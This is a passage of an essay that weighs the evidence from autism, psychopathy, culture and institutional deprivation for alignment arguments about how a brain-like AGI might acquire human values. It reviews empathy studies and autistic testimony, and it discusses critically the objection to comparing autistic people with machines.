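A simpler explanation is that the first result was partly due to chance. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, a follow-up to the 2020 study, describes a sample that works out at only three chains of each type. Scores within a chain are not independent. Nobody can pass on a detail the previous person left out, so one forgetful participant near the start lowers every later score. The original analysis treated the 72 scores as independent, which made the result look more certain than it was. The 2025 analysis allowed each chain its own starting level and rate of loss.

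The findings on rapport are also weaker than the 2025 paper implies. On a scale from 0 to 500, participants who told the story rated rapport about 36 points lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones, and about 33 points lower in autistic chains, so the autistic and mixed chains differed by only two or three points. These figures do not support the statement in Crompton and colleagues' discussion that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to other autistic people. Listeners rated rapport about 20 points higher when they knew whether the person telling the story was autistic.

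Retelling a story is also a limited test of empathy, since a participant can repeat every detail without any idea of what the other person feels. All the participants spoke fluently, and their average IQ was high. Within those limits, the experiment counts against the missing-instincts argument. If autistic people lacked the instincts for understanding others, chains made up only of autistic people should have done clearly worst. The only sign of this was that they lost detail from the fictional story slightly faster, a result that the researchers had not predicted and that barely reached statistical significance.

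### Self-advocacy

There is plenty of evidence in public life that autistic people can give moral reasons that others recognise, however well or badly they retell a story. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation run by autistic people, has campaigned for years against a residential school in Massachusetts that uses electric shocks to control disabled residents' behaviour. Most of its campaigners will never be at risk of such treatment. They argue from cruelty, consent and dignity, reasons that non-autistic people can follow.

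Smaller examples show people applying their principles to new cases. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz quote from interviews with six autistic adults, who stressed care and fairness more than loyalty and authority. One attached conditions to authority rather than rejecting it, saying that those who hold it "have special responsibilities that they are morally bound to fulfill". Another asked for a change in values, without claiming to be exempt, saying that "we need to get past our own bias" and stop measuring people against a standard.

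Autistic people also defend their values against experts. Researchers often describe strict adherence to moral rules in autism as "moral rigidity". According to Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz, an autistic woman who posts on TikTok as Lanna replied that it should be called integrity, because rules ought to apply to everyone equally. This is an ordinary moral argument about when to make exceptions, and one can disagree with it on moral grounds. The young man who wanted police to arrest a hungry mother, for example, was also applying a rule equally.

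Some self-advocates and researchers criticise their own field. Manalili and colleagues, a group that includes neurodivergent researchers, want more research on autistic people of colour, because the usual picture of autism centres on white people. They also acknowledge that they do not all mean the same thing by "neurodiversity".

Testimony can also separate motives that an experiment would lump together. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz describe interviews with autistic teenagers, many of whom did not want to be "cool". Some did not understand the rules of being cool or could not cope with how often they changed. Others understood the rules but thought being true to themselves mattered more. A measure of how much these teenagers tried to impress their classmates might have given both groups the same score.

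All this is strong evidence that at least some autistic people hold human values in the full sense, as goals they endorse on reflection and can justify to others. Campaigning for years to benefit strangers is stronger evidence of caring than fluent moral argument, which people can produce without caring.

### Byrnes and his autistic readers

A discussion under Byrnes's post on the intense world theory shows how testimony can bear directly on an argument about reward. Byrnes accepted the theory's basic idea, that autistic people get too much from social signals. He suggested that most people understand others by briefly and automatically simulating their feelings, which triggers feelings in response. In autism, he proposed, these responses are so strong that they become unpleasant, and the child learns to avoid the simulation. The child then uses general intelligence to build a separate model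 of people, much as a programmer might work out complicated software, but this model lacks the strong innate connection to the brainstem.

If Byrnes is right, the robustness argument becomes much stronger, because kind autistic adults would have become kind while mostly avoiding the mechanism that, in his theory, makes other people's happiness rewarding.

Several of Byrnes's autistic readers recognised themselves in parts of this account. One had built a model of human beings "from first principles" out of scientific, historical and economic writing. Another had built one by questioning parents and other kind people, but disputed the reason Byrnes gave, because this reader did not find it painful to simulate other people's feelings. The reader wrote "that's awsome" about the rare occasions when simulation worked, and said it usually failed because neurotypical people were too different and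 because the reader wanted strong evidence before trusting an impression. A third commenter similarly proposed that autistic people do use simulation, but that it predicts poorly when other people's minds differ from theirs.

Painful simulation of other people's feelings is different evidence from unreliable simulation. Someone whose simulation is unreliable, but who enjoys sharing a friend's feelings when it works, still has Sympathy Reward, so that person's kindness would not show that values survive the loss of Sympathy Reward.

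The readers also disagreed about social skill. One, who has an autism diagnosis, wrote that autistic people's social problems come mostly from acting differently, which makes others nervous, rather than from failing to read faces. On this view, neurotypical people are no better at reading faces in general and just have more practice with the most common kind of person. Another replied that autistic people are worse than neurotypical people at understanding neurotypical people, and only about equal to them at understanding one another. Both were generalising from personal experience, which the first admitted trusting over academic studies.

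Byrnes's reply roughly distinguished cognitive empathy from affective empathy. He agreed that neurotypical instincts are not especially good at cognitive empathy, and that people treat neurotypical misreadings as normal and autistic ones as pathological. But he kept to his theory about affective empathy, the feelings people have in response to other people's feelings.

The accounts of Byrnes's readers cannot settle the rest of the dispute. One autistic person who enjoys simulating others does not refute Byrnes, because he did not say that all autistic people find it unpleasant, only that this happens "at least sometimes". He also places the avoidance of simulating others in early childhood, which adults remember poorly. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to find out how common each experience is and measure how people respond to others' feelings.

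### Limits of testimony

Readers who comment on an essay about neuroscience are not a random sample of autistic people, and neither are campaigners or authors. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz chose well-known autistic writers whose work is easy to find in English. One of their sources is Star Ford's book *A Field Guide to Earthlings*, which 72% of its Amazon reviewers gave five stars. Many of its readers presumably bought it because they already felt as Ford does.

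Ford's book also shows that people describe their own motives better than other people's. Ford advises autistic readers to replace the neurotypical word "friend" with "strategic ally", and describes manipulation as a main purpose of neurotypical communication. Few neurotypical people would recognise their friendships in this description. If autistic testimony corrects non-autistic theories about autism, neurotypical testimony should also correct Ford. The two groups may also differ less than either thinks, since Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz note that people on general employment forums often complain about hierarchy and pointless rules too.

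The most serious gap in these accounts is among people who speak little or not at all. Some can type or use a communication device, and their accounts are especially valuable. Others have supposedly written through facilitated communication, in which an assistant supports the person's hand or arm at a keyboard. When researchers showed the assistant and the autistic person different pictures, the typed answers usually named what the assistant had seen. Jaswal and Akhtar cite several chapters from a 2005 book edited by Douglas Biklen, who popularised facilitated communication in the United States. Some of its contributors may well have typed for themselves, but a reader has to check who produced the words before treating a chapter as testimony.

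People can also be wrong about themselves. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. Crompton and colleagues mention a study in which non-autistic people said they had helped an autistic person, although the researchers could find no sign of it. Autistic people are not immune to such errors. Alexithymia makes some of these errors more likely, and people who have spent years camouflaging, or imitating typical behaviour to fit in, may find it hard to tell a learned answer from a conviction.

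Self-reports are especially likely to be wrong about causes. Rizzo and Röck report in *Autistics as empathic subjects. Phenomenology and Intense World Theory* that many autistic people feel the intense world theory describes their experience well. One describes a world of "strong emotions, too intense to be handled". Rizzo and Röck acknowledge that the theory still lacks sufficient scientific support. The testimony is good evidence that these people find emotions overwhelming. But people can't feel their own neural circuits, so it can't show that over-reactive circuits in the neocortex are responsible.

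These limits don't justify ignoring testimony. Laboratory studies also miss many of the people whom testimony misses, and the best evidence on autistic values comes from questionnaires, which rely on self-report too. A sensible rule is to give a person's account the most weight on what they want, feel and endorse now, and much less on how they came to be that way.

### The objection to comparing autistic people with machines

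Many autistic people and researchers object to any comparison between autistic people and AI. The comparison has a history that includes *The Blank Slate* (2002), where Steven Pinker named autistic people together with robots and chimpanzees as reminders that people need innate equipment to learn a culture. In *Automating Autism* (2020), Os Keyes found that AI researchers who design systems for autistic people often write about them in dehumanising ways. Keyes argued that AI ethics is badly placed to notice this because its usual approaches start from personhood and agency, which many people already deny to autistic people. Rua Williams, who studies technology and disability, has criticised research on robots that teach autistic children social skills, partly because it treats the children as rather like machines.

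Manalili and colleagues argue that cognitive scientists dehumanise neurodivergent people by treating them as objects of study and not as people with something to say about the research, and that theories of deficit have served to justify harmful treatments. They also accuse the field of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. A doctor commits one kind of epistemic injustice by dismissing a patient's account of pain because of the patient's accent. Manalili and colleagues apply the term to research that is about a marginalised group but does not include it.

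These criticisms combine an ethical objection with an evidential one. The ethical objection is that comparing autistic people to AI demeans them or encourages others to treat them badly. The evidential objection is that researchers who leave autistic people out will get autism wrong, so arguments that use the comparison probably have false premises. Either objection could be true even if the other were false.

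The ethical objection is much stronger against some of the three arguments than others. The missing-instincts argument places autistic people on a scale between neurotypical people and AI, so a reader could easily conclude that autistic people are less human than everyone else. The robustness argument uses autistic people's lives to show what humans in general can become, and Pope used blind people in the same way. The competence argument mentions autistic people alongside people with psychopathy, which is likely to offend some readers, although it implies nothing about anyone's worth.

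Comparing AI with autistic people can do more harm than comparing it with neurotypical people, because autistic people have heard for decades that they are like machines. A defender could answer that alignment researchers often compare AI with neurotypical people too. Shard theory, for example, uses an ordinary friendship as a model for how an AI might acquire values. But hardly anyone concludes from this that neurotypical people are like machines.

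The evidential objection has to be judged premise by premise. Autistic people's testimony about loneliness and overwhelming emotion counts against the idea that they are short of social feeling, on which the missing-instincts argument partly relies. The same testimony also weakens the robustness argument, which is much more flattering to autistic people but depends on their social reward having been different.

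The two objections call for different remedies. A writer can answer much of the ethical objection by dropping the scale that runs from human to machine and by asking autistic people to comment before publication. Byrnes made a similar request when he invited readers to tell him if anything in his post was wrong, "dumb, or offensive". He had mentioned a newspaper article claiming that applied behaviour analysis, which trains children through reward and punishment, could "cure" autism. A reader told him that many autistic people who had been through it described it as harmful, and that it controls behaviour without curing anything. Byrnes replied that he had not known this. The exchange did not affect his theory of why autistic people avoid simulating others, which still needs to be tested by experiment.

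## The comparison with psychopathy

The robustness argument may be mistaken, because autistic people's concern for others may have grown out of a reward that autism leaves intact, such as the pain of seeing someone suffer. If so, autism doesn't show that concern for others would develop without that reward.

To find out what happens without that reward, researchers need to study people in whom it is weak. People with psychopathy are the natural choice because they have less concern for others but seem to understand them about as well as anyone does.

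### What psychopathy is

Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* describes psychopathy as a personality disorder that combines antisocial behaviour with shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and an inability to feel guilt. Unlike the psychopaths in films, most people with the condition are not especially sadistic.

In prisons and courts, clinicians usually assess psychopathy with the revised Psychopathy Checklist. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* explains that the checklist has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 2, and that the usual threshold is 25 or 30 points out of 40. One item is callousness and lack of empathy, so people with psychopathy have less concern for others partly by definition. Experiments can still test whether they respond differently to suffering, which might explain their lack of concern. In children, psychologists refer to callous-unemotional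 traits, such as not caring about other people's feelings, rather than diagnosing psychopathy.

In 1944 Hans Asperger described a group of autistic children as having "autistic psychopathy". German psychiatrists then used "psychopathy" for personality disorders in general. In *Novel epigenetic, quantitative, and qualitative insights on the socialness of autism*, Brown and Foxley-Webb (2019) blame Asperger for confusing autism with psychopathy, and think this probably led clinicians to overlook autistic people's wish for company.

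### Feeling for others and understanding them

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) was the first direct comparison of the two kinds of empathy in both conditions. The study tested 96 English boys aged 9 to 16. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies (serious conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits), 21 were autistic, 23 had conduct problems without the callous traits, and 31 had none of these.

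To measure concern, the researchers asked each boy to imagine hurting another boy and to rate how much he would care about the consequences. When they imagined doing it to get something they wanted, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about the victim's feelings, and more about being the boss, than the comparison group did. They also said they would feel less bad about what they had done than the autistic boys did. The autistic boys' answers were similar to the comparison group's.

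To measure understanding, the researchers told participants a story in which a boy hides chocolate from a girl without knowing that she is watching through the window. They then asked where the boy thinks she will look for it. Participants also described cartoons in which two triangles move as if, for example, one were tricking the other.

| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies | Autistic | Comparison |
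|---|---|---|---|
| Fear they would feel in frightening situations (1 to 4) | 2.28 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Guilt they would feel after doing wrong (1 to 4) | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Understanding beliefs in the story (out of 14) | 14.0 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| Describing intentions in the cartoons (out of 20) | 12.3 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| Callous-unemotional traits, as rated by teachers | 41.7 | 26.8 | 20.0 |

The autistic boys did worse than the comparison group on both tests of understanding. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from the comparison group on either, and Jones and colleagues concluded that their understanding was intact. The evidence for this is limited, because almost everyone got the story right, so that test could hardly have revealed a difference, and on the cartoons the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored slightly closer to the autistic boys than to the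 comparison group.

The finding about concern is more convincing, because the questions told the boys what the victim felt. A boy who has trouble working out that a friend is sad could still say how much he would mind. Bad behaviour probably does not explain the result, since boys with conduct problems alone did not differ from the comparison group, although their conduct problems were also less severe. Still, the boys all rated their own caring, and the difference in guilt was not statistically significant.

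Teachers rated the autistic boys as more callous and unemotional than the comparison boys, even though they reported as much concern for victims as the comparison boys did. Either the autistic boys overstated their concern or, more probably, some of their teachers mistook an unusual manner for indifference.

Maguire, Warman and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024) and found much the same contrast in several. In a German study of 192 boys, Schwenck and colleagues found that boys with conduct disorder and callous traits had less affective empathy than all the other groups but no reduction in cognitive empathy, while the autistic boys had difficulty with cognitive empathy. Among 110 British adults, Lockwood and colleagues found that psychopathic traits were associated with weaker emotional responses to other people, and autistic traits with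 poorer perspective-taking. Few of these adults would have had either diagnosis, so the result is only indirect evidence about autism or psychopathy.

Contagious yawning and itching separated autistic traits from psychopathic traits more clearly. Most people yawn when they see someone else yawn, and many start to itch when they see someone scratch. Among 97 American students, those with strong autistic traits caught fewer yawns, but this was at least partly because they looked less at the eyes. Students with strong psychopathic traits caught fewer yawns and itches regardless of where they looked. Catching an itch is very different from caring about a person in pain, but it is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer.

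### Where the contrast breaks down

Some results do not fit this division. Two of the studies in the review found that children with callous traits had trouble both understanding other people and feeling for them. A brain-scanning study of 79 teenage boys included an autistic group and a group with conduct disorder and callous traits. Both groups had weaker amygdala responses than other boys during a task about sharing emotions, although the reductions were in different places.

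Affective empathy is not reliably intact in autism either. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* describes an experiment in which 34 autistic people and 33 others read short accounts of emotional situations and imagined a friend or a stranger in them. The autistic group reported weaker feelings for both. They also reported weaker feelings when they imagined themselves in the situations, which suggests a general difference in emotion, or in reporting it, rather than indifference to others in particular.

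Part of the disagreement comes from treating two reactions as one. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* separates personal distress, which is anxiety at the sight of suffering, from empathic concern, which is compassion for the sufferer. A distressed person may leave the room instead of helping. Maguire and colleagues describe a study of British students in which those with strong autistic traits reported more personal distress than those with weak ones, but about the same empathic concern. Empathic concern matters more for the robustness argument.

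The claim that psychopathic people lack empathy faces a more serious challenge. In *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues collected 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist. Of the studies' 1,672 statistical results, 89% were not significant, and the team found little evidence that people with high scores lack empathy.

This count somewhat overstates the evidence against the contrast, because it includes tests of recognising emotions and understanding other minds, where the contrast predicts no difference. Also, most of the studies tested offenders, whose empathy may be lower than average even when their checklist scores are low. But the larger studies, which should detect a real difference more often, found significant results less often than the small ones, as one would expect if many of the positive findings were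 flukes.

In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) tested 227 adults in Britain. People with stronger psychopathic traits reported less affective empathy, both on a questionnaire and when rating how much they empathised with people in photographs, but they were no worse at choosing the right word for what those people felt. This supports the usual contrast, although the scale for psychopathic traits has its own section on affective empathy, so some of the correlation comes from overlap between the measures. The contrast probably holds on average, most clearly for callous traits, but it is less secure than its long popularity suggests.

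Some people may have both conditions. In one study, 22% of autistic adolescents scored above a cut-off for callous-unemotional traits that was meant to pick out the top 6% of the population. In a second study, 51% did. These figures are probably too high. Maguire and colleagues point out that nobody has validated the scales for autistic children, and a child who seldom shows feelings can easily seem unemotional. Only 17% of the high scorers in the second study had conduct problems.

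Rogers and colleagues called the combination of autism and psychopathic traits a "double hit". They studied 28 autistic boys at a residential school for students with violent or otherwise difficult behaviour. The boys' psychopathic traits were unrelated to how severe their autism was or how well they understood other minds. But boys with many such traits were worse than boys with few at telling moral rules from conventions and at recognising sadness.

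This study comes closest to the comparison the robustness argument requires. All the boys were autistic, so autism cannot explain why some had more trouble with moral rules than others. Callous traits might explain it, though it would take a study of far more than 28 boys to be confident.

### The philosophers' dispute

Philosophers were arguing about autism and psychopathy years before Jones and colleagues ran their experiment, because they wanted to know whether morality rests on feeling or reason. David Hume thought morality grew out of sympathy, roughly what people now call empathy. Immanuel Kant thought moral agents act out of respect for principles that would hold for anyone in their position.

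Jeanette Kennett sided with Kant in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002). The usual explanation for the amorality of people with psychopathy is that they lack empathy. Kennett replied that autistic people lack it too, yet many of them are conscientious, so a lack of empathy cannot explain the amorality. She proposed that autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that people with psychopathy do not. They can see that another person's interests give them a reason to act, even if they find it hard to work out what those interests are. Jefferson and Sifferd repeat one of her examples, in which an autistic teenager with perfect pitch made a generous proposal that didn't fit most households' needs: a constitutional amendment requiring every home to have a piano and keep it in tune.

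Victoria McGeer agreed that morality does not need empathy but thought it still needs feeling. According to Driver's *Caring and Empathy* (2010), McGeer held that people may be moved by compassion, concern for their place in society, or concern for their place in a cosmic order. She suggested that a strong desire for order lies behind many autistic people's attachment to rules. If so, an autistic person who insists on a moral rule is acting on a feeling, though not compassion.

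Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith set out the problem as four claims, which cannot all be true:

1. Morality comes only from empathy.
2. People without empathy should therefore have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett and McGeer both gave up the claim that morality comes only from empathy. In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, de Vignemont and Frith instead asked whether autism is a counterexample to Hume. It is one only if autistic people lack the kind of empathy that morality requires, and people can have difficulty understanding others without lacking it. In *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (2005), they had distinguished thinking of someone in relation to oneself, as "you", from thinking of them as a person with a life independent of one's own. A boy who has trouble with the second way of thinking might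 be upset by his sister's tears when she is in front of him, and so not be indifferent to her, but fail to think about how she is getting on once she has left.

Bollard (2013) made the objection explicit in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*. Kennett's argument works only if autistic people and people with psychopathy lack the same thing, and Bollard argued that they do not. In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who did notice reacted, and went on to comfort the parent, as often as other children did. Bollard quoted the autistic writer Jim Sinclair, who described the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

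Bollard also questioned Kennett's evidence for reverence for reason. Sinclair once met someone who was sobbing with grief, realised that the person needed help and did not know what to do. Kennett took this as an example of wanting to do the right thing, whatever it might be. But the same behaviour would also fit if Sinclair had been moved by the person's distress, or had wanted to do what people normally do.

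Showing that Kennett was wrong about empathy would not prove Hume right. Driver, who defends a version of Hume's view, points out that a doctor sorting the wounded after a disaster has to suppress the feelings they arouse to help them. Driver concludes that morality requires caring about others but does not require catching their emotions. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that people with psychopathy are impaired in practical reasoning as well as in emotion, so a follower of Kant can explain their behaviour too. Even if Maibom is right, the competence argument still holds, because a few capable people with psychopathy are enough to support it.

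The robustness argument makes the same mistake about "social reward" that Kennett makes about "empathy". Each term covers several things, and we have no reason to expect that a weaker pull towards faces, less pleasure in praise and less pain at a friend's suffering would all affect a person's values in the same way.

### Byrnes's conjecture

At the end of *The Intense World Theory of Autism*, Byrnes suggested how the two conditions could differ at the level of reward. He called this idea a "dim world theory of psychopathy" and described it as "my own wild speculation". In his account, autistic people avoid simulating others' feelings because their own response is too strong, whereas people with psychopathy barely respond at all. Social instincts would then have little influence on either group for most of the day.

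Byrnes gives the example of lying to someone's face as part of a scheme to make them miserable. He expects most people to find this overwhelming and autistic people to find it even more so. He expects people with psychopathy to find it stimulating, because only something so extreme makes them feel anything.

If Byrnes is right, the theory supports the robustness argument less than it first seems to. An autistic girl who learned to avoid simulating others would miss many small pleasures of sharing their happiness, but cruelty would still feel terrible to her, perhaps worse than it does to other children. She would therefore keep the part of social reward that does most to stop people from hurting one another.

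The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Byrnes looked briefly for studies of sensory sensitivity in psychopathy and found little, though he later pointed to research linking a low resting heart rate to violent crime. Maguire and colleagues describe a study of 109 children in Cyprus in which boys with strong callous traits had weaker skin responses (a sign of bodily arousal) to sad and frightening material. This fits the idea of a dim world. But autistic traits had no clear effect on skin responses, so the study does not support the idea that autistic people react too strongly.

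Byrnes also predicted that nobody could be both autistic and psychopathic. The boys in the "double hit" study are evidence against this, unless their high scores reflect something other than psychopathy. In 2024 he narrowed the theory to a large subset of people with antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed in people who persistently violate the rights of others. He said some people receive this diagnosis because they are quick to anger.

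He has since suggested that Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward are both very weak in the most typical cases of psychopathy, while a separate drive to dominate others may be strong. The boys in the English study who cared less about their victims and more about being boss would fit this description. But if both rewards are weak, we cannot tell from psychopathy which of them moral concern depends on.

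### Which changes in social drives matter

Together, autism and psychopathy make it unlikely that all changes in social drives affect values in the same way. The simplest explanation of the difference between the two groups is that moral concern depends more on being moved by other people's pain than on being drawn to their faces or wanting their praise.

The comparison does not prove this, because psychopathy involves more than one weak reward. People with psychopathy may also feel less fear, so they learn less from the threat of punishment, and they may reason badly about their own futures. Some may have become callous through abuse or neglect. Researchers call this secondary psychopathy, to distinguish it from a primary form with largely biological causes. People with the secondary form may have been born with ordinary rewards.

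Even so, the robustness argument has to be more specific. Autism may be evidence that values survive a weaker interest in company, but not that they survive the loss of sympathy, and psychopathy gives some reason to think they do not.

The missing-instincts argument may also rest on the wrong human comparison. A machine that modelled people accurately but did not care about their welfare would resemble a person with psychopathy more than an autistic person. If a brain-like AGI developed values as humans do, its programmers might be able to leave out the pleasure of seeing a smile without making it callous, but leaving out distress at another's pain would be much riskier.

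## Other routes to the same values: shared culture and compensatory learning

The woman in the invented case from the start of the discussion grew up with her brother, with the same parents, school and laws. Somebody taught them both that lying is wrong, so if both now refuse to lie for an employer, the reason may have little to do with what they found rewarding in infancy. She also spent years deliberately studying people, and may have needed that effort to reach the same values as her brother.

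According to the robustness argument, lives like hers show that human values do not depend on getting the rewards exactly right. But if teaching or effort made up for the difference in reward, such lives support that conclusion only for minds that receive the same teaching or make the same effort.

### Three causes of adult values

Innate reward, culture and deliberate learning can all shape adult values. Culture and deliberate learning could therefore be keeping autistic people's values much the same as other people's, even though their innate reward differs. In the robustness argument, the similar values are evidence that innate reward matters little, but the argument doesn't account for the other two causes.

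Suppose everyone in a town drinks milk with added vitamin D. Skin also makes vitamin D in sunlight, so a doctor compares night-shift workers, who see little sun, with gardeners, and finds that both groups have plenty of the vitamin. The doctor can reassure the night-shift workers. But it would be a mistake to conclude that people in a town without this milk need no sunlight.

Shared culture confounds the comparison between autistic and non-autistic people in a similar way. Statisticians usually use "confounder" for a cause that differs between two groups, such as age, and they can often adjust for it. Shared culture is harder to deal with because there is no difference between the groups to adjust for.

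The boxes on the left also affect one another. A child who enjoys other people's company may take in more of their culture, and a bad upbringing can change how a child responds to rewards. Studying people for years also requires a motive.

### How much of morality people learn

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, has argued that more of morality comes from culture than most evolutionary theorists think. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) covers norms of every kind, from rules about hats to the prohibition of killing.

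Nearly everyone agrees that children learn the content of many norms from other people. The dispute is about the mental equipment for handling norms. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans inherit one mechanism that detects the norms of the people around them, and another that stores those norms and supplies the motive to obey them and to punish anyone who doesn't. Heyes thinks that people inherit nothing so specialised, and that children develop the ability in two overlapping stages:

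1. A small child learns to comply in the way that animals learn many other things. A boy hands over a toy, gets a hug, and is more likely to hand over a toy next time. He needs no idea of a rule.
2. As he grows older, he begins to notice what other people expect of him. He learns, largely from conversation, to think of actions as allowed, required or forbidden.

Reading is important in many societies, but people invented it too recently to have evolved a special mechanism for it. Heyes thinks that the adult way of thinking about norms, like reading, is something each generation builds in the next, although it is far older than writing.

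The evidence comes from language, family, school and law. Children use words such as "must" and "should" more often when their parents do. Among 10- to 15-year-olds, the quality of conversations with parents and friends about moral questions predicted how the children's moral reasoning developed. The most helpful conversations were those in which the parent or friend asked for the child's opinion and checked that they had understood it. In a sample aged 5 to 86, people with more years of formal education did better on a standard test of moral reasoning. In games with money, people with experience of institutions that effectively punish selfishness gave more to others.

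Most of these findings are correlations with other possible explanations. Parents pass on genes as well as vocabulary, and a thoughtful child may draw adults into thoughtful conversations. The test of moral reasoning measures how people justify their answers, which a callous person could learn to do well. The games come closer to measuring what people do, but players who gave more were no more likely to punish those who gave little. Heyes takes this as a sign that the institutions had trained a habit of giving without instilling a belief that giving is right. So there is better evidence that culture shapes how people reason about morality than that it makes them care.

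One objection to Heyes is that norms have long mattered to human survival, so natural selection should have favoured genes that gave children a head start in learning them. Heyes replies with research on fear. People notice snakes unusually readily, apparently for genetic reasons, but learn to fear them by the same process that would teach them to fear a flower. Evolution could similarly have made children attentive to other people without giving them a special mechanism for learning norms. The objection is therefore not decisive, but this does not show that Heyes is right, and Heyes offers the theory as something to test.

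The robustness argument has this problem whichever side of the dispute is right. Even if Sripada and Stich are right, the autistic woman and her brother learned from the same people what counts as a lie and when lying is wrong.

### Why studies within one society cannot settle the matter

Twin studies typically find that political, religious and moral attitudes are moderately heritable, and that growing up in the same household makes people only a little more alike. Upbringing could still affect values more than these findings suggest, because the studies compare people within one society and so cannot measure the effect of anything that everyone in it shares. In a country where everybody drives on the left, for example, upbringing explains why they do so, but a twin study could not detect its effect because there is no variation. Culture may set a society's average values in the same way,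 while genes account for much of the spread around that average.

Research on values has the same limitation when it compares autistic people with others from their own country. Hu and colleagues, for example, compared autistic Brazilians with other Brazilians. If they had found no difference, they could not have told from the data how much of the resemblance came from Brazilian culture. Repeating the study in Japan and Germany would not help if each team again made comparisons only within one country.

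A better study would compare autistic and non-autistic adults across societies. Heyes cites research that describes India and Japan as "tight" cultures, with many strict norms and little tolerance of people who break them, and the Netherlands and Ukraine as "loose" ones. Researchers could ask both groups in Japan and the Netherlands the same questions about authority and fairness. If autistic adults' answers differed between the two countries as much as non-autistic adults' did, culture would be shaping autistic people's values as strongly as anyone's. If autistic adults gave much the same answers in both countries while non-autistic adults did not, culture would be a poorer explanation of autistic people's values.

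### Culture may depend on social reward

A defender of the robustness argument can reply that culture and reward are not really separate causes. This reply gets some support from Heyes's theory that humans inherit a "starter kit" for learning from one another, which includes a tendency to attend to faces and voices and a greater sensitivity to social rewards. Hugs and smiles are especially important when a child first learns to comply. Adults seem to learn in a related way. When people rate a face's attractiveness and then hear that others agree, their brain's reward system responds, whereas disagreement activates areas that process punishment.

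*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval a still larger role. It argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history because people can learn from them quickly and with little risk. A child who is scolded learns to leave a poisonous mushroom alone without eating it. A young farmer who sees an elder's displeasure can correct a bad technique at once, instead of waiting a year for the crop to fail.

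If learning a culture depends this heavily on approval, a child who finds approval less rewarding should absorb less of the culture. Autistic adults who endorse care and fairness as strongly as anyone else would then be better evidence for robustness than the objection from culture allows, because they would have had to learn the culture, too, with a weaker social reward. But their social reward may always have been strong enough for them to learn it. This explanation is at least as likely, since the differences in reward that researchers have measured are modest.

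Children can also learn norms with little social reward, by listening to instructions or watching what happens to others. Heyes adds that people and animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike unexpected events. In several experiments, young children watched an adult use an object one way, then protested when a puppet used it differently. Heyes suggests that they may simply have disliked the surprise. Many autistic children find surprises particularly hard, so this route might make them more attached to the customs around them than other children are. This is a conjecture, and it would explain strictness about rules better than concern for a stranger.

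Heyes and Byrnes also seem to disagree about what happens once the rewards stop. In one of Heyes's examples, a Victorian girl stands up whenever an adult enters the room, and the adults reward her with smiles. After many repetitions, standing itself comes to feel good, and she no longer needs the smiles. Byrnes thinks the brain unlearns a desire that no longer predicts reward. If Heyes is right, an autistic adult's honesty could be the lasting result of childhood training, whereas if Byrnes is right, something must still be rewarding it.

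### Children adopted from Romanian institutions

Ideally, researchers would measure what upbringing contributes by changing it while holding genes constant. Depriving children of care for an experiment would be unethical, but Romanian state institutions had already subjected infants to extreme neglect in the 1980s. After the regime fell, families in Britain and other countries adopted some of these children.

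The British psychiatrist Michael Rutter and his colleagues began following 165 of the adoptees in the mid-1990s, along with 52 children adopted within the UK. Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution in their first few months and stayed for up to 43 months. Rutter's team found marked autistic features, a pattern they called "quasi-autism", in 26 of the 101 children who had spent more than six months in an institution. *Controversies in autism* reports that a Dutch team also found 13 of 80 Romanian adoptees scoring in the autistic range.

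*The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) followed the British group into their twenties. The group's difficulties had largely persisted, even after some 20 years in well-functioning families. Of those with quasi-autism, 59% were unemployed, compared with 11% of adoptees who had experienced little or no deprivation. But those with quasi-autism got on with their adoptive parents as well as the other adoptees did, and were about as satisfied with their lives.

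The researchers considered whether the children might have been autistic for genetic reasons. Parents might have been more likely to give up a child who already seemed unusual, but most of the children entered the institutions too young for anyone to notice signs of autism. The families might also have had a higher risk of autism, but the known risk factors are far too weak to produce so many cases. Deprivation is therefore the most plausible cause.

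In *What Is Distinctive About Autism Arising Following Severe Institutional Deprivation?* (Rodriguez-Perez, Chandler and colleagues, 2025), the team compared these adoptees with autistic children from London who had no such history. Parents reported their child's autistic traits on a questionnaire. At age 11, the London children had nearly twice as many traits on average. At age 15, when the comparison used a different group of London children, the scores did not differ significantly.

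One question on the form is closer to values than the rest, because it asks whether the child tries to comfort a parent who is sad or hurt. These are the percentages whose parents said no:

| | Age 11 | Age 15 | Early twenties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian adoptees with quasi-autism | 28% | 32% | 15% |
| Children adopted within the UK | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Autistic children from London | 43% | 42% | Not tested |

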